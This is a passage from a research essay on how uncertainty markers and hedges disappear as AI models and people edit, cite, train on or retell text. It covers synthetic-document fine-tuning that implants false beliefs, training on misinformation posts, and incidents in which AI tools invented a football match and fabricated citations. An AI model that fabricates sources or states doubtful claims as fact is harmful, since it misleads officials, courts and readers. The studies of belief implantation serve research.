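Most of the damage here came from a few large failures, not from the gradual weakening that repeated paraphrasing can cause in a hedge. Pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and many other pairs did almost no harm. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one large failure in 38% of its runs, but only 6.5% of them had one in the first pair. Someone who checks the first two edits and finds nothing wrong may therefore stop checking too early. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it, and a reader is less likely to notice an altered figure than a missing page.

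These edits were difficult, and the models were also given unneeded files on the same topic. A one-page briefing note should fare better. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Models have also improved quickly on this test, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. The newest models may well do better.

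Laban and colleagues didn't test uncertainty markers. Their scoring programs compare things such as the ingredients, steps and tips in a recipe, so they might not detect a missing "may". But each edit starts from the latest version of the document, as it would in an office. If a model drops "[unverified]" in the third edit, the text used for the fourth won't show that the tag was there.

### Training on text labeled false

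Published documents may later become training data for another model. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models receive this text without metadata, so they have to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones mainly by style. A warning stored only in a file's properties won't reach the model. Several researchers have tested whether a warning in the text itself helps.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that supported a false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They then asked the model questions to test whether its answers fitted the claim. Some claims were plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to the LIV Golf league, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

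In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also pointed out which parts were false. The notices weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones. The model could understand the notices, though. When the researchers asked it directly whether such a document was trustworthy, it easily recognized it as false.

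One method that did work was to put the false claim into chats instead of documents, with an instruction at the top of each to pretend that the claim was true. When Slocum and colleagues later removed the instruction and asked about the claim, the model no longer endorsed it. The same instruction in ordinary documents helped less, and chats that were only labeled false still implanted the plausible claims. They suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role, which would fit the results, but they didn't test this directly.

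In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) ran a similar test on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. One set of about 10,000 invented documents reported that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics, with emphatic labels before and after each document stating that none of this had happened. Across four sets of labeled documents, the trained model treated the claims as false in only about 9% of its answers. For the Sheeran claim, the figure was 22%, the same as without the labels.

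Penman changes the training process instead of the text. An extra module edits the gradients, the signals that adjust a model during training, so that the model learns the content of chosen documents as fiction. The model then treated the claims as false about 91% of the time, and its scores on two general tests didn't fall. However, someone has to choose the documents in advance, and the documents in these runs had no labels, so the method doesn't make a model act on the warnings that writers put in their own text. Penman also worked alone, used one small model and found that the effect disappeared when training adjusted the model in smaller steps.

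Penman suggests that the labels may do so little simply because the warning is short compared with the document, which repeats the false claim at length. If so, a marker attached to each claim might work better than a notice at the top. *It's All Training* (2026) offers some support for this. It trained models on reasoning text in which symbols marked individual claims as confident or uncertain, and the models learned to use the symbols fairly sensibly. When a model's reasoning contained mostly uncertain symbols, its output was less accurate, and all but the smallest of the four models also made 15–20% fewer claims. These results show that models can learn from markers on individual claims, but not that a model trained on "The repairs will cost £40 million [unverified]" will retain the doubt along with the figure.

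The form of the warning may matter too. A user of the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan, reported that in fine-tuning tests, a plain notice that the document was false had little effect on the model's belief in the claim. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or having a credible expert deny the claim, reduced that belief significantly in the same tests. Both probably resemble ordinary text more closely than a bare notice.

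These results probably don't apply directly to a draft with a few tags in it. The researchers labeled claims as false, whereas "[unverified]" leaves open whether the claim is true. They also trained models on thousands of documents about the same claim. Slocum and colleagues found that a false belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so a model is unlikely to learn anything about the Tarrow Bridge from one archived briefing note.

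A claim that spreads widely online may affect a model's answers without appearing thousands of times in its training text. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them were charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on text that included 100 passages from such posts, less than 2% of the total. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The result varied between training runs, from 2 of 12 answers to 8 of 12.

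When Tian and Rizoiu trained the model on corrected versions of the same posts, it asserted arson arrests in only 3 of 36 answers. They didn't test labels, and the studies are too different to compare directly, but rewriting the false sentence seems to have helped much more here than putting a warning above it did in the other experiments.

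## What do human editors and readers do with markers?

People were dropping uncertainty markers long before language models existed, though how often they do it varies widely. Journalists often repeat an overstatement that someone else made first, even though they get much of the blame. Readers respond to markers, but less than a writer might hope, and a marker on one claim may lead them to think the unmarked claim beside it has been checked.

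### How a statement becomes a fact

Sociologists who observed a hormone laboratory in the 1970s sorted scientists' statements into five types, from the most speculative to the most fact-like:

1. Speculation, mostly in private talk or at the end of a paper.
2. A tentative claim that comments on the evidence ("seems to be").
3. A claim that comes with its source ("was reported to be").
4. A plain statement, as in a textbook.
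5. Something so widely accepted that nobody mentions it except to a newcomer.

On this account, much of a laboratory's work is trying to move its own claims down the list. "The structure was reported to be X" becomes "The structure is X" once colleagues stop mentioning the report. A colleague can move a claim back up by adding a qualifier, as when one scientist objected that another's test might simply be measuring melatonin.

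Qualifiers can disappear without anybody being dishonest. A scientist who needs a finding to start the next experiment has little reason to repeat the doubts about it. The sociologists traced 62 later citations of one of the laboratory's papers. In 31 of them, the citing scientists stated its conclusion as fact in their introductions. Only four papers added new data that confirmed it, and one raised doubts about a test.

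The account leaves out whether removing a claim's qualifiers was justified. It treats new data as one of several ways to persuade colleagues, so a claim can end up as a plain statement whether other laboratories have confirmed it (proper removal) or nobody has retested it (marker loss). The sociologists could hardly have told these cases apart, because they understood little of the chemistry and relied mainly on grammar.

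They also noticed that adding a reference to a claim can remind readers that it is only somebody's claim, but can also give them a reason to believe it. "According to the county" is ambiguous in the same way in the bridge note.

### Citing a hedged finding

Ecologists seem to keep a hedge about two-thirds of the time when they cite one another's hedged findings. In a small sample of five hedged findings from papers published in 1980 and 1981, with ten later citations of each, 32 of the 50 citations kept a hedge. In one of the other 18, the citing author dropped "suggests" from a finding that branches attacked by larvae abort more fruit, and wrote that herbivores "can increase the rate of fruit abortion".

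There is little sign that authors dropped hedges because they knew of new evidence. If they had, hedges should become rarer as evidence builds up. Authors kept a hedge in 7 of 9 citations from the first five years and 13 of 21 from the last five, a difference that could easily be chance. In 1989, two authors cited the same paper on how fish feed. One wrote that a fish "may learn" to exploit new resources, and the other wrote that bluegill "learn" to feed more efficiently. Both had the same literature to draw on, so new evidence probably doesn't explain the difference.

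The sample probably overstates how well hedges survive at full strength, because a citation counted as hedged even if its hedge was weaker than the original. It also excluded papers that hedged a finding in the discussion but stated it flatly in the abstract.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied what happens when this goes on for years by tracing one belief through 242 medical papers and the 675 citations that connected them. The belief was that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis.

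Part of the belief was that the protein appears before other signs of damage. The researchers who first proposed this wrote that the deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper cited them and stated as fact that the deposits come first. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting the claim about timing, but nine of them were to papers that didn't address timing. He uses the term "citation transmutation" for the conversion of a hypothesis into fact through citation alone.

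Authors could have kept a hedge more easily if they had cited the contrary evidence. Ten papers contained original data on whether β amyloid was present. Four supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this group, although nobody had refuted the other six. One of those six reported no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as support.

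Review articles then spread the belief further. Greenberg counted every chain of citations that carried support from one paper to another, and 63% ran through a single review with no original data. A reader who checked a claim against that review would have found it stated confidently, with references. The £40 million figure in the bridge note gained its apparent support in much the same way, when a second document repeated it.

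Greenberg is a neurologist who works on muscle disease, and he chose the belief himself. A colleague checked the extraction of text and citations for 17% of the papers. One case can't establish how often hypotheses come to be stated as fact in this way, but readers can easily check each step because the wording of each paper is public.

### Press offices and journalists

Health news often overstates research, and scientists tend to blame journalists. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories to find out where the overstatement starts.

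They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. For causal claims, they used a scale running from "associated with" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". They also looked for health advice that was stronger than the paper's, and for animal results presented as if they applied to people.

The same group later examined press releases from medical and scientific journals in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016). Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the university study with newer press releases.

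| Type of claim | Press releases | Releases exaggerated | News exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News exaggerated after a faithful release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal | Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Causal | Universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal to human | Universities, 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animal to human | Universities, 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |
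| Advice | Universities, 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | Journals, 2011 | 23% | 46% | 25% |
| Advice | Universities, 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |

In the first study, 92 stories followed a release with an exaggerated causal claim and 169 followed a faithful one. Based on the percentages in the table, about 75 stories in the first group and 30 in the second were exaggerated, so roughly seven in ten exaggerated stories followed a release that had already exaggerated the finding. Sumner and colleagues also mention earlier research on clinical trials, in which only four of 41 news stories contained spin that was missing from the journal abstract.

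So when a press release is faithful to the paper, journalists mostly are too, at least in claims about causes and animal research. This fits the comparison by Belem and colleagues, in which human writers of science news distorted certainty much less often than models did. But the press release studies are observational, and their figures would look much the same if tempting results led press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently.

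The result for advice did not replicate in the newer sample, where stories were no more likely to contain exaggerated advice when the release did. Bratton and colleagues think their definition of exaggeration may explain this, because a journalist who adds a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate would count as exaggerating if the paper contained no advice.

In the combined university and journal data, only about 15% of the press releases that gave explicit advice included a caveat about it, and 14% of those on correlational research included one about the causal claim. The data give press officers little reason to fear that journalists will cut a caveat or that it will reduce coverage. When a release had a caveat, the odds that a news story had one too were more than nine times as high. Journalists covered 48% of the releases with caveats about advice and 56% of those without, but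 only 29 releases had such a caveat, and Sumner and colleagues found no evidence that caveats reduce coverage. In the earlier university sample, releases with caveats about causes got slightly more coverage.

Exaggerated press releases don't seem to get much more coverage either, although a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found they were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Press offices can also change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports such a change in its title, though the timing alone wouldn't prove that the research caused it.

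### The Iraq estimate

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs and published an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Bush administration cited the white paper in its case for war. Two years later, the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two documents and found that the public one lacked many of the classified one's caveats. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* sets the main passages side by side.

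The classified version began a sentence about biological weapons with "We judge that Iraq has", which the white paper shortened to "Iraq has". The white paper also dropped the words "although we have little specific information" from a sentence about chemical stockpiles, and omitted a footnote in which the Air Force's intelligence director disagreed about the purpose of Iraq's drones.

Officials told the committee that they had removed "we" for reasons of style. Nobody had settled which agency's name would appear on the white paper, so the intelligence officer in charge asked the drafter to avoid "we", which might refer to no one. He also thought the heading "Key Judgments" made it clear that everything under it was an assessment, so in effect he relied on one heading to replace the markers on individual sentences. The committee concluded that the public had received a misleading picture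 of what the agencies believed.

Writers could avoid "we" and still hedge. A 1998 white paper on Iraq used the word only once but kept phrases such as "probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests". An editor with a good reason to delete certain words needs to check what other meaning would be lost with them, and it seems that nobody did in 2002.

Style doesn't explain every change. Someone added "potentially against the U.S. homeland" to the sentence about delivering biological weapons, and the officials responsible for the document could not tell the committee who had done it. The committee's vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller, pointed out that the changes all made Iraq sound more dangerous.

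One hedge moved. The classified version read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named chemical agents. The white paper stated the renewed production as a fact and then listed the agents after the words "probably including". A reader would naturally conclude that the agencies were sure about the production and unsure only about which chemicals were involved. Counting hedges would not reveal the change, because each version has one.

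Keeping every caveat would have let the public see how thin the evidence was, but it would not have corrected the underlying judgments. Some sentences in the classified version were already too firm, including one that stated without qualification that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. Two CIA analysts told the committee that this sentence should have included "we assess" or "we judge". But most analysts believed that fixing such errors would not have changed their main conclusions, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

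### What readers do with a hedge

Readers notice that a claim is hedged, but Bratton and colleagues report that readers in a separate study did not consistently distinguish between mild hedges such as "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with". Scientists treat these as different claims, and a change from "associated with" to "might increase" counted as exaggeration in the press release studies. Some of the exaggeration in the table may therefore have made little difference to readers.

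*Generics in science communication* measured the effect of hedging more directly. Peters and colleagues gave 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees 18 research conclusions, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Each person saw a third of the conclusions as plain general statements, a third in the past tense and a third with "might" or "the study suggests". The researchers also collected 50 sets of answers from each of two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

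Across all these participants, hedging a finding lowered ratings of how widely it applied by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its credibility by 0.14. Using the past tense lowered ratings of how widely it applied slightly more, by 0.36, but raised credibility by 0.05, so a writer can apparently narrow a claim without making it less believable.

Psychologists rated the plain statements 0.32 points less widely applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points less. Experts in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. ChatGPT-5 rated the statements 0.25 points more widely applicable than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points more. ChatGPT-5's credibility ratings were more than one point higher than the laypeople's.

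This matters when someone else edits a specialist's text. A biomedical researcher may write "Statins reduce the risk" and expect colleagues to supply the limits. An editor from another field, or a model, is likely to read the sentence more broadly, with no marker to show its limits. But the researchers did not measure how familiar people were with each finding, so some of the gap may come from knowledge of the subject rather than a different way of reading.

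Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best suited a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "This study suggests" and 6% preferred the plain statement. ChatGPT-5 preferred the plain statement in 26 of its 50 answers. Many people disliked "might", and one complained that a writer "doesn't need any study at all to say that". That objection is fair, but an editor who shares it would do better to replace "might" with a description of the evidence than to delete it.

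Hedges in a model's answers can change how people use those answers. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This is a problem for formal documents, which usually avoid "I".

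Zhou and colleagues, who found that older models rarely hedged, also tested how readers respond to models' answers. People relied heavily on the answers whether they were stated plainly or included an expression of certainty such as "I'm certain".

### Remembering the warning

A reader may respond sensibly to a marker at first but remember only the claim a few days later. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, when Carl Hovland and colleagues noticed that a film sometimes became more persuasive over time, which became known as the sleeper effect. One explanation was that people forget the reason to distrust a message sooner than the message itself.

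Later researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect. In 1974, Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald failed to find it in a series of experiments and asked whether it was time to lay the effect to rest. A 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that it occurs only when both the message and the warning make a strong impression at first, and that it is more likely when the warning comes after the message. That is a reason to put "according to a post on a residents' forum" before the £40 million rather than in a footnote.

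In a 2005 study, Ian Skurnik and colleagues told people that certain health claims were false, some of them once and others three times. Three days later, older adults were more likely to misremember a claim as true if they had been told three times that it was false than if they had been told once. The repetition had apparently made the claim familiar, and they had forgotten the warning.

If this were common, a tag that repeated a doubtful claim could do more harm than good. Later evidence is mostly against it. In 2017, Briony Swire and colleagues found that older adults gradually lost the benefit of a correction, but their belief in the claim did not rise above its starting level. In 2020, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested claims that people had never heard before, where the risk should be greatest because the correction itself introduces the claim. Across three experiments with 1,718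 people and a one-week delay, they found substantial evidence against such a backfire.

So a warning probably loses its effect over time rather than making readers more likely to believe the claim. However, these experiments used claims labeled false, and the effect of a milder warning like "[unverified]" may fade sooner. The official's director could read "may have caused" today and sincerely repeat "cable corrosion" as the cause in a meeting next week.

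### How readers take the claims without a marker

When some claims in a text have markers, readers may assume that someone has checked the rest. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this with news headlines in 2020 and called it the implied truth effect. When no headline had a warning, people were willing to share about 30% of the false ones. When some of the false headlines had warnings, people were willing to share about 16% of those, but about 36% of the false headlines without a warning.

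Not every study has found this effect. In an experiment published around the same time, Katherine Clayton and colleagues saw no change in how accurate people thought untagged headlines were after seeing tags on others. The effect may be small, or it may depend on whether readers believe that somebody is checking everything. Readers of an office document have more reason to believe that than people scrolling through social media, so the effect could well be stronger in office documents, but the headline experiments can't show whether it is.

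The figures from Pennycook and colleagues give a rough idea of what is at stake. If a share *m* of the false claims have markers, and readers respond as they did to the headlines, they will pass on

16*m* + 36(1 − *m*)

percent of the false claims. Without any markers they would pass on 30%. The two are equal when *m* is 0.3, so on these assumptions, marking fewer than about a third of the false claims would be worse than marking none.

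In the earlier example of a 1,000-claim draft, the model marked 60 of the 100 false claims. Readers would then pass on about 24% of the false claims, a worthwhile improvement. If a rewrite stripped 40% of the markers, only 36 of the false claims would still be marked, and readers would pass on about 29%. Nearly all the benefit would be gone, even though more than half of the markers remained. Real readers won't follow this formula exactly, and the size of the effect probably depends on the share of claims marked.

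Suppose a rewrite of the bridge note keeps only one tag and reads "Cable corrosion closed the Tarrow Bridge. The closure began on 9 November [unverified]." The director will probably think that someone checked the whole note and doubted only the date, but the date is right and the cause is wrong. Without the tag, the director might have asked whether anyone had checked the note.

Marking the checked claims as well should help. When Pennycook and colleagues also labeled some true headlines as verified, people were willing to share only about 27% of the unlabeled false ones, slightly fewer than when no headlines had labels. A missing label no longer implied that a headline had passed a check. In the bridge note, the official could replace "[unverified]" with "[confirmed by county engineer]" after her phone call, instead of just deleting the tag. Because the cause and the cost would have no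 such label, readers could then tell that nobody had confirmed them.

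## In which cases did a doubtful or unchecked claim become stated fact?

In most of the documented cases, nobody deleted a visible marker. Someone used a language model for research or drafting and passed the result on without saying so, and the next person assumed that somebody had checked it. The cases fall into four types, and one document can contain several:

- Marker lost: an earlier version had a marker, and a later one states the claim without it.
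- Placeholder filled with invention: a model replaced a gap with something made up.
- Status not passed on: someone knew that the text came from a model or was only a draft, but the next person wasn't told.
- Never marked: there is no sign that anyone recorded a doubt.

### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its supporters. The city's Safety Advisory Group had decided on 16 October that they should get no tickets. Such groups advise councils on the safety of events, and this one relied mainly on West Midlands Police. The Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine the force's evidence. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the chief inspector's preliminary findings, based on about 200 documents and 20 interviews.

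After the decision drew heavy criticism, the group's chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing. Their report for a meeting on 24 October stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. One interviewee told the inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

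The force's leaders were slow to find this out. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs on 1 December that the reference to the match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorized and that nobody had told Guildford about it at first, although others in the force knew by 6 January.

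The person who ran the search knew the match came from Copilot, but the report left this out and presented the match like any other fact. Neither document reproduces Copilot's answer, so it is unclear whether it contained a hedge or a link that someone then omitted.

The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the group made its decision eight days before it received the report. Cooke reviewed recordings of the police briefings on 7 and 16 October and found them largely accurate. But on 10 October, before the decision, the gold commander (the officer in overall charge of the operation) sent the group's chair a letter about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the questionable information in that letter came from an AI search. The group met again on 24 October for what its chair called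 "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The invented match was in the papers for that meeting, and the ban stayed in place.

### How the police account of Amsterdam hardened

The match got most of the attention, but Cooke lists seven other inaccurate statements in the same report, all about Amsterdam. Six of them went beyond the evidence.

| What the police report stated | What the inspectors found |
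|---|---|
| 5,000 officers were deployed | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Over 200 fans were linked to the Israeli military | Several sources merged and wrongly stated as fact |
| Fans tore down Palestine flags | Three recorded incidents involving flags |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| Fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group |
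| Several officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

Most of these statements turn one incident into several. The river claim also swaps the victim and the attackers.

The origin of each error is hard to establish. West Midlands officers discussed Amsterdam with Dutch commanders in a video meeting on 1 October, which nobody recorded. The officer who took notes by hand turned them into an email and then threw them away, and the participants' accounts differ. The mistakes could have started with something the Dutch said, with the notes, with the email or with someone's later reading of official Dutch reports. The Home Affairs Committee also saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. A model may therefore have contributed to the report's seven exaggerations as well as to the invented match.

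According to the force's own records, the Dutch commanders gave a figure of about 2,000 officers, and the letter of 10 October used that figure. Two weeks later, the report gave 5,000. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but in connection with a match played by Israel's national team in Paris. Guildford later told MPs that the 5,000 was a "professional assumption". Police planners have to make assumptions, but the report stated this one as fact, without the word "assumed" to show the group what kind of figure it was.

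One hedge did disappear. The October report described 500–600 Maccabi fans as "apparently intentionally targeting Muslim communities". On 21 November, an assistant chief constable wrote to the Home Affairs Committee that between 500 and 600 fans "deliberately targeted Muslim communities". Neither source gives any sign that someone had confirmed the fans' intentions in between, so this is marker loss. Keeping "apparently" would not have been enough, because it cast doubt only on the intention, and the Dutch police disputed the rest of the claim. They told the inspectors that fans had targeted individuals and that there was no serious disorder outside the city center. Most of Amsterdam's Muslim neighborhoods are outside the center.

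The police also dropped a spoken caveat. Before the ban, the force consulted the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, whose representative warned that he did not speak for Birmingham's Jewish community. The police nevertheless told the advisory group on 7 October that "Jewish community groups" had raised concerns. The force's assessment of the effect on local communities also recorded synagogue leaders' worries without noting that the force had not heard them directly, so readers would have assumed that somebody had spoken to the synagogues.

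Several people could have caught these errors. The force has an intelligence unit that validates information, but some of the report's contents bypassed it, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in writing the report. The advisory group could have compared the account with public records of what happened in Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the group instead accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterward, which the committee thought gave the police a chance to "further harden their evidence". The force then based its main messages to the media on the same report.

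Cooke attributes much of this to confirmation bias, saying the force expected Maccabi's fans to be the problem and gave too much weight to evidence that they were. That would explain why nearly all the errors in the table make the fans look worse. It doesn't explain the West Ham error, because no disorder was alleged at that match. Checking the fixture list would have caught that error, while the errors about flags and taxi drivers could be found only by going back to the Dutch reports and counting. The Sunday Times made a similar check in November by asking the Dutch police about the report, parts of which they did not recognize.

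The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates the police in England and Wales, said in an update on 26 August 2026 that it is investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. It also says the 24 October briefing "underpinned the decision" to ban the fans, which conflicts with Cooke's dates unless the IOPC means the later decision to keep the ban.

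West Midlands Police has since barred the use of AI in similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The ban would have prevented the claim about the West Ham match, but not the figure of 5,000 officers if that was an assumption, or the firmer wording of the November letter if a person wrote it.

### An invented disease

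In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students how text from the web reaches chatbots. The team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The first blog post appeared in mid-March, and the preprints followed on 26 April and 6 May.

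At least one of the preprints included the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), is less direct. Its methods section describes "fifty made-up individuals", and "made-up" occurs twice more in the body. The stated funder is the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". A careful reader would almost certainly notice all this, although in a study of eyelid color "made-up" could also mean wearing makeup.

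None of these warnings is in the abstract, which many people read instead of the paper. The abstract calls bixonimania "a recently identified dermatological condition" and reports a trial with fifty participants. A dermatologist might notice that it mentions skin types Q and Z, when the standard scale runs from I to VI, but it never says that the study is invented. It does say that the condition "is hypothesized to be linked" to blue light and that the findings "suggest" a cause. These hedges express doubt only about the cause and treat the disease as real, much like the misplaced "probably" in the white paper on Iraq's weapons.

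The preprint's reference list also gave the false impression that other researchers were already studying the disease. Three of its nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published the name anywhere.

Chatbots soon described bixonimania as real. In April 2024, according to *Nature* as quoted in Smithsonian magazine, Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it. Some of these answers came from questions that named bixonimania, which implied that it exists, and others came from descriptions of symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the chatbots first suggested more likely causes, such as allergies and conjunctivitis, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled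 those out and mentioned screens.

How the disease got into the chatbots' answers is less certain than retellings suggest. Osmanovic Thunström emphasizes Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that developers use as training data. But developers usually need months to turn new web pages into a finished model, and the April answers came within about six weeks of the first blog post. Web search is a likelier route for those answers, although training could have played a part later. It is also hard to say that the chatbots left out the preprints' warnings, because the first preprint went online only in the last few days of April and the second didn't exist yet. The blog posts may well have been the source.

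The claim entered the scientific literature through an article in the journal Cureus about dark skin around the eyes, which cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The cited preprint contained warnings, but the article stated the claim without them, so this is a case of marker loss. Its authors may have read only the abstract, or taken the reference from a chatbot or another paper without opening the preprint, but no public information shows which. The journal's reviewers and editors also missed the problem.

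Osmanovic Thunström believes the article led chatbots to present the disease as real with more confidence, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she doesn't describe a test that separates the article's effect from that of the preprints and blogs.

Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and *Nature* reported the experiment on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, almost two years after posting it. The server gave the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content", and its notice still lists the invented authors, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic (roughly "lying loser"), Thurberg and Deep. Several chatbots began to give correct answers after the *Nature* article, so a widely read correction apparently worked better than the warnings inside the papers.

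The experiment's text differs from an ordinary draft because the researchers wanted the claim to spread and wrote it to look credible. Still, a journal article repeated a preprint's claim without the statement that it was made up, and the same readers would probably not keep a "may" either.

### A "[cite]" that a model filled in

In 2024, opponents of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes challenged it in federal court in *Kohls v. Ellison*. The state's attorney general submitted an expert declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration, which Hancock signed under penalty of perjury, cited two academic articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

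Hancock explained the errors in a second declaration. He had drafted the text with help from GPT-4o, pasting in notes where he had written "[cite]" as a reminder to add a reference later. He believed that GPT-4o had treated "[cite]" as an instruction and generated a reference. He then failed to notice that the draft cited articles he had never read.

This is the clearest example of a placeholder being replaced with an invented source, and the replacement did more damage than deleting the placeholder would have. Readers who see "[cite]" at the end of a sentence can tell that support is missing. If the placeholder had been deleted, a lawyer might still have noticed that the sentence had no source and asked for one. The invented article made the sentence look supported when it wasn't.

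The claims may have been sound. Hancock stood by the substance of his declaration and offered real articles to support the two points. Judge Laura Provinzino still excluded the declaration in January 2025 and refused to let the state file a corrected one. She accepted that he hadn't meant to mislead anyone, but held that citing fake sources in a sworn statement had destroyed his credibility with the court. She noted that he normally ran the references in his academic articles through citation software but hadn't done so here.

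The attorney general's office said it had not known about the false references, and its lawyers evidently hadn't looked them up. Opposing lawyers checked the references and, about two weeks after the state filed the declaration, asked the court to exclude it.

Probably no one would know about the "[cite]" placeholder if Hancock hadn't disclosed it. It didn't appear in the finished declaration, so without his account it would look like the model simply made up two sources.

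### References that were called placeholders afterward

Also in 2024, Alaska's education department drafted a resolution asking for limits on phones in schools. The Alaska Beacon, a news site, reported in October that four of the resolution's six references were to nonexistent articles in real journals. Nothing in the document indicated that a model had helped to write it.

Education commissioner Deena Bishop told the Beacon that she had used generative AI for a first draft and sent board members corrected references before they met. The Beacon reported that some of the errors were still in the version she said the board had voted on. A department spokesperson said many of the sources had been placeholders while staff reviewed the final ones.

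Readers can recognize "[cite]" as a placeholder, but an invented article with a title, a journal and a year looks like a real one. If the department's account is right, some of its staff knew that the references were temporary, but nothing in the document showed this. If they realized it only after the Beacon asked, the references were never marked as temporary. Either way, there is no evidence that anyone deleted a visible placeholder, so this case is less like Hancock's than the shared word "placeholder" suggests.

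After the Beacon's questions, the department replaced the references online but kept a claim that phone restrictions were linked to less stress and better grades. The new reference for that claim led to a study of mental health that had not looked at grades. The original reference had been invented, which was a reason to check whether the claim was true, but someone seems to have looked for a source to fit it instead.

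### An outline passed between two law firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in a federal court in California, two law firms represented the same client. A lawyer at the first firm used the AI tools CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to outline a brief. He sent the outline to colleagues at the second firm, K&L Gates, who worked its contents into the brief and filed it.

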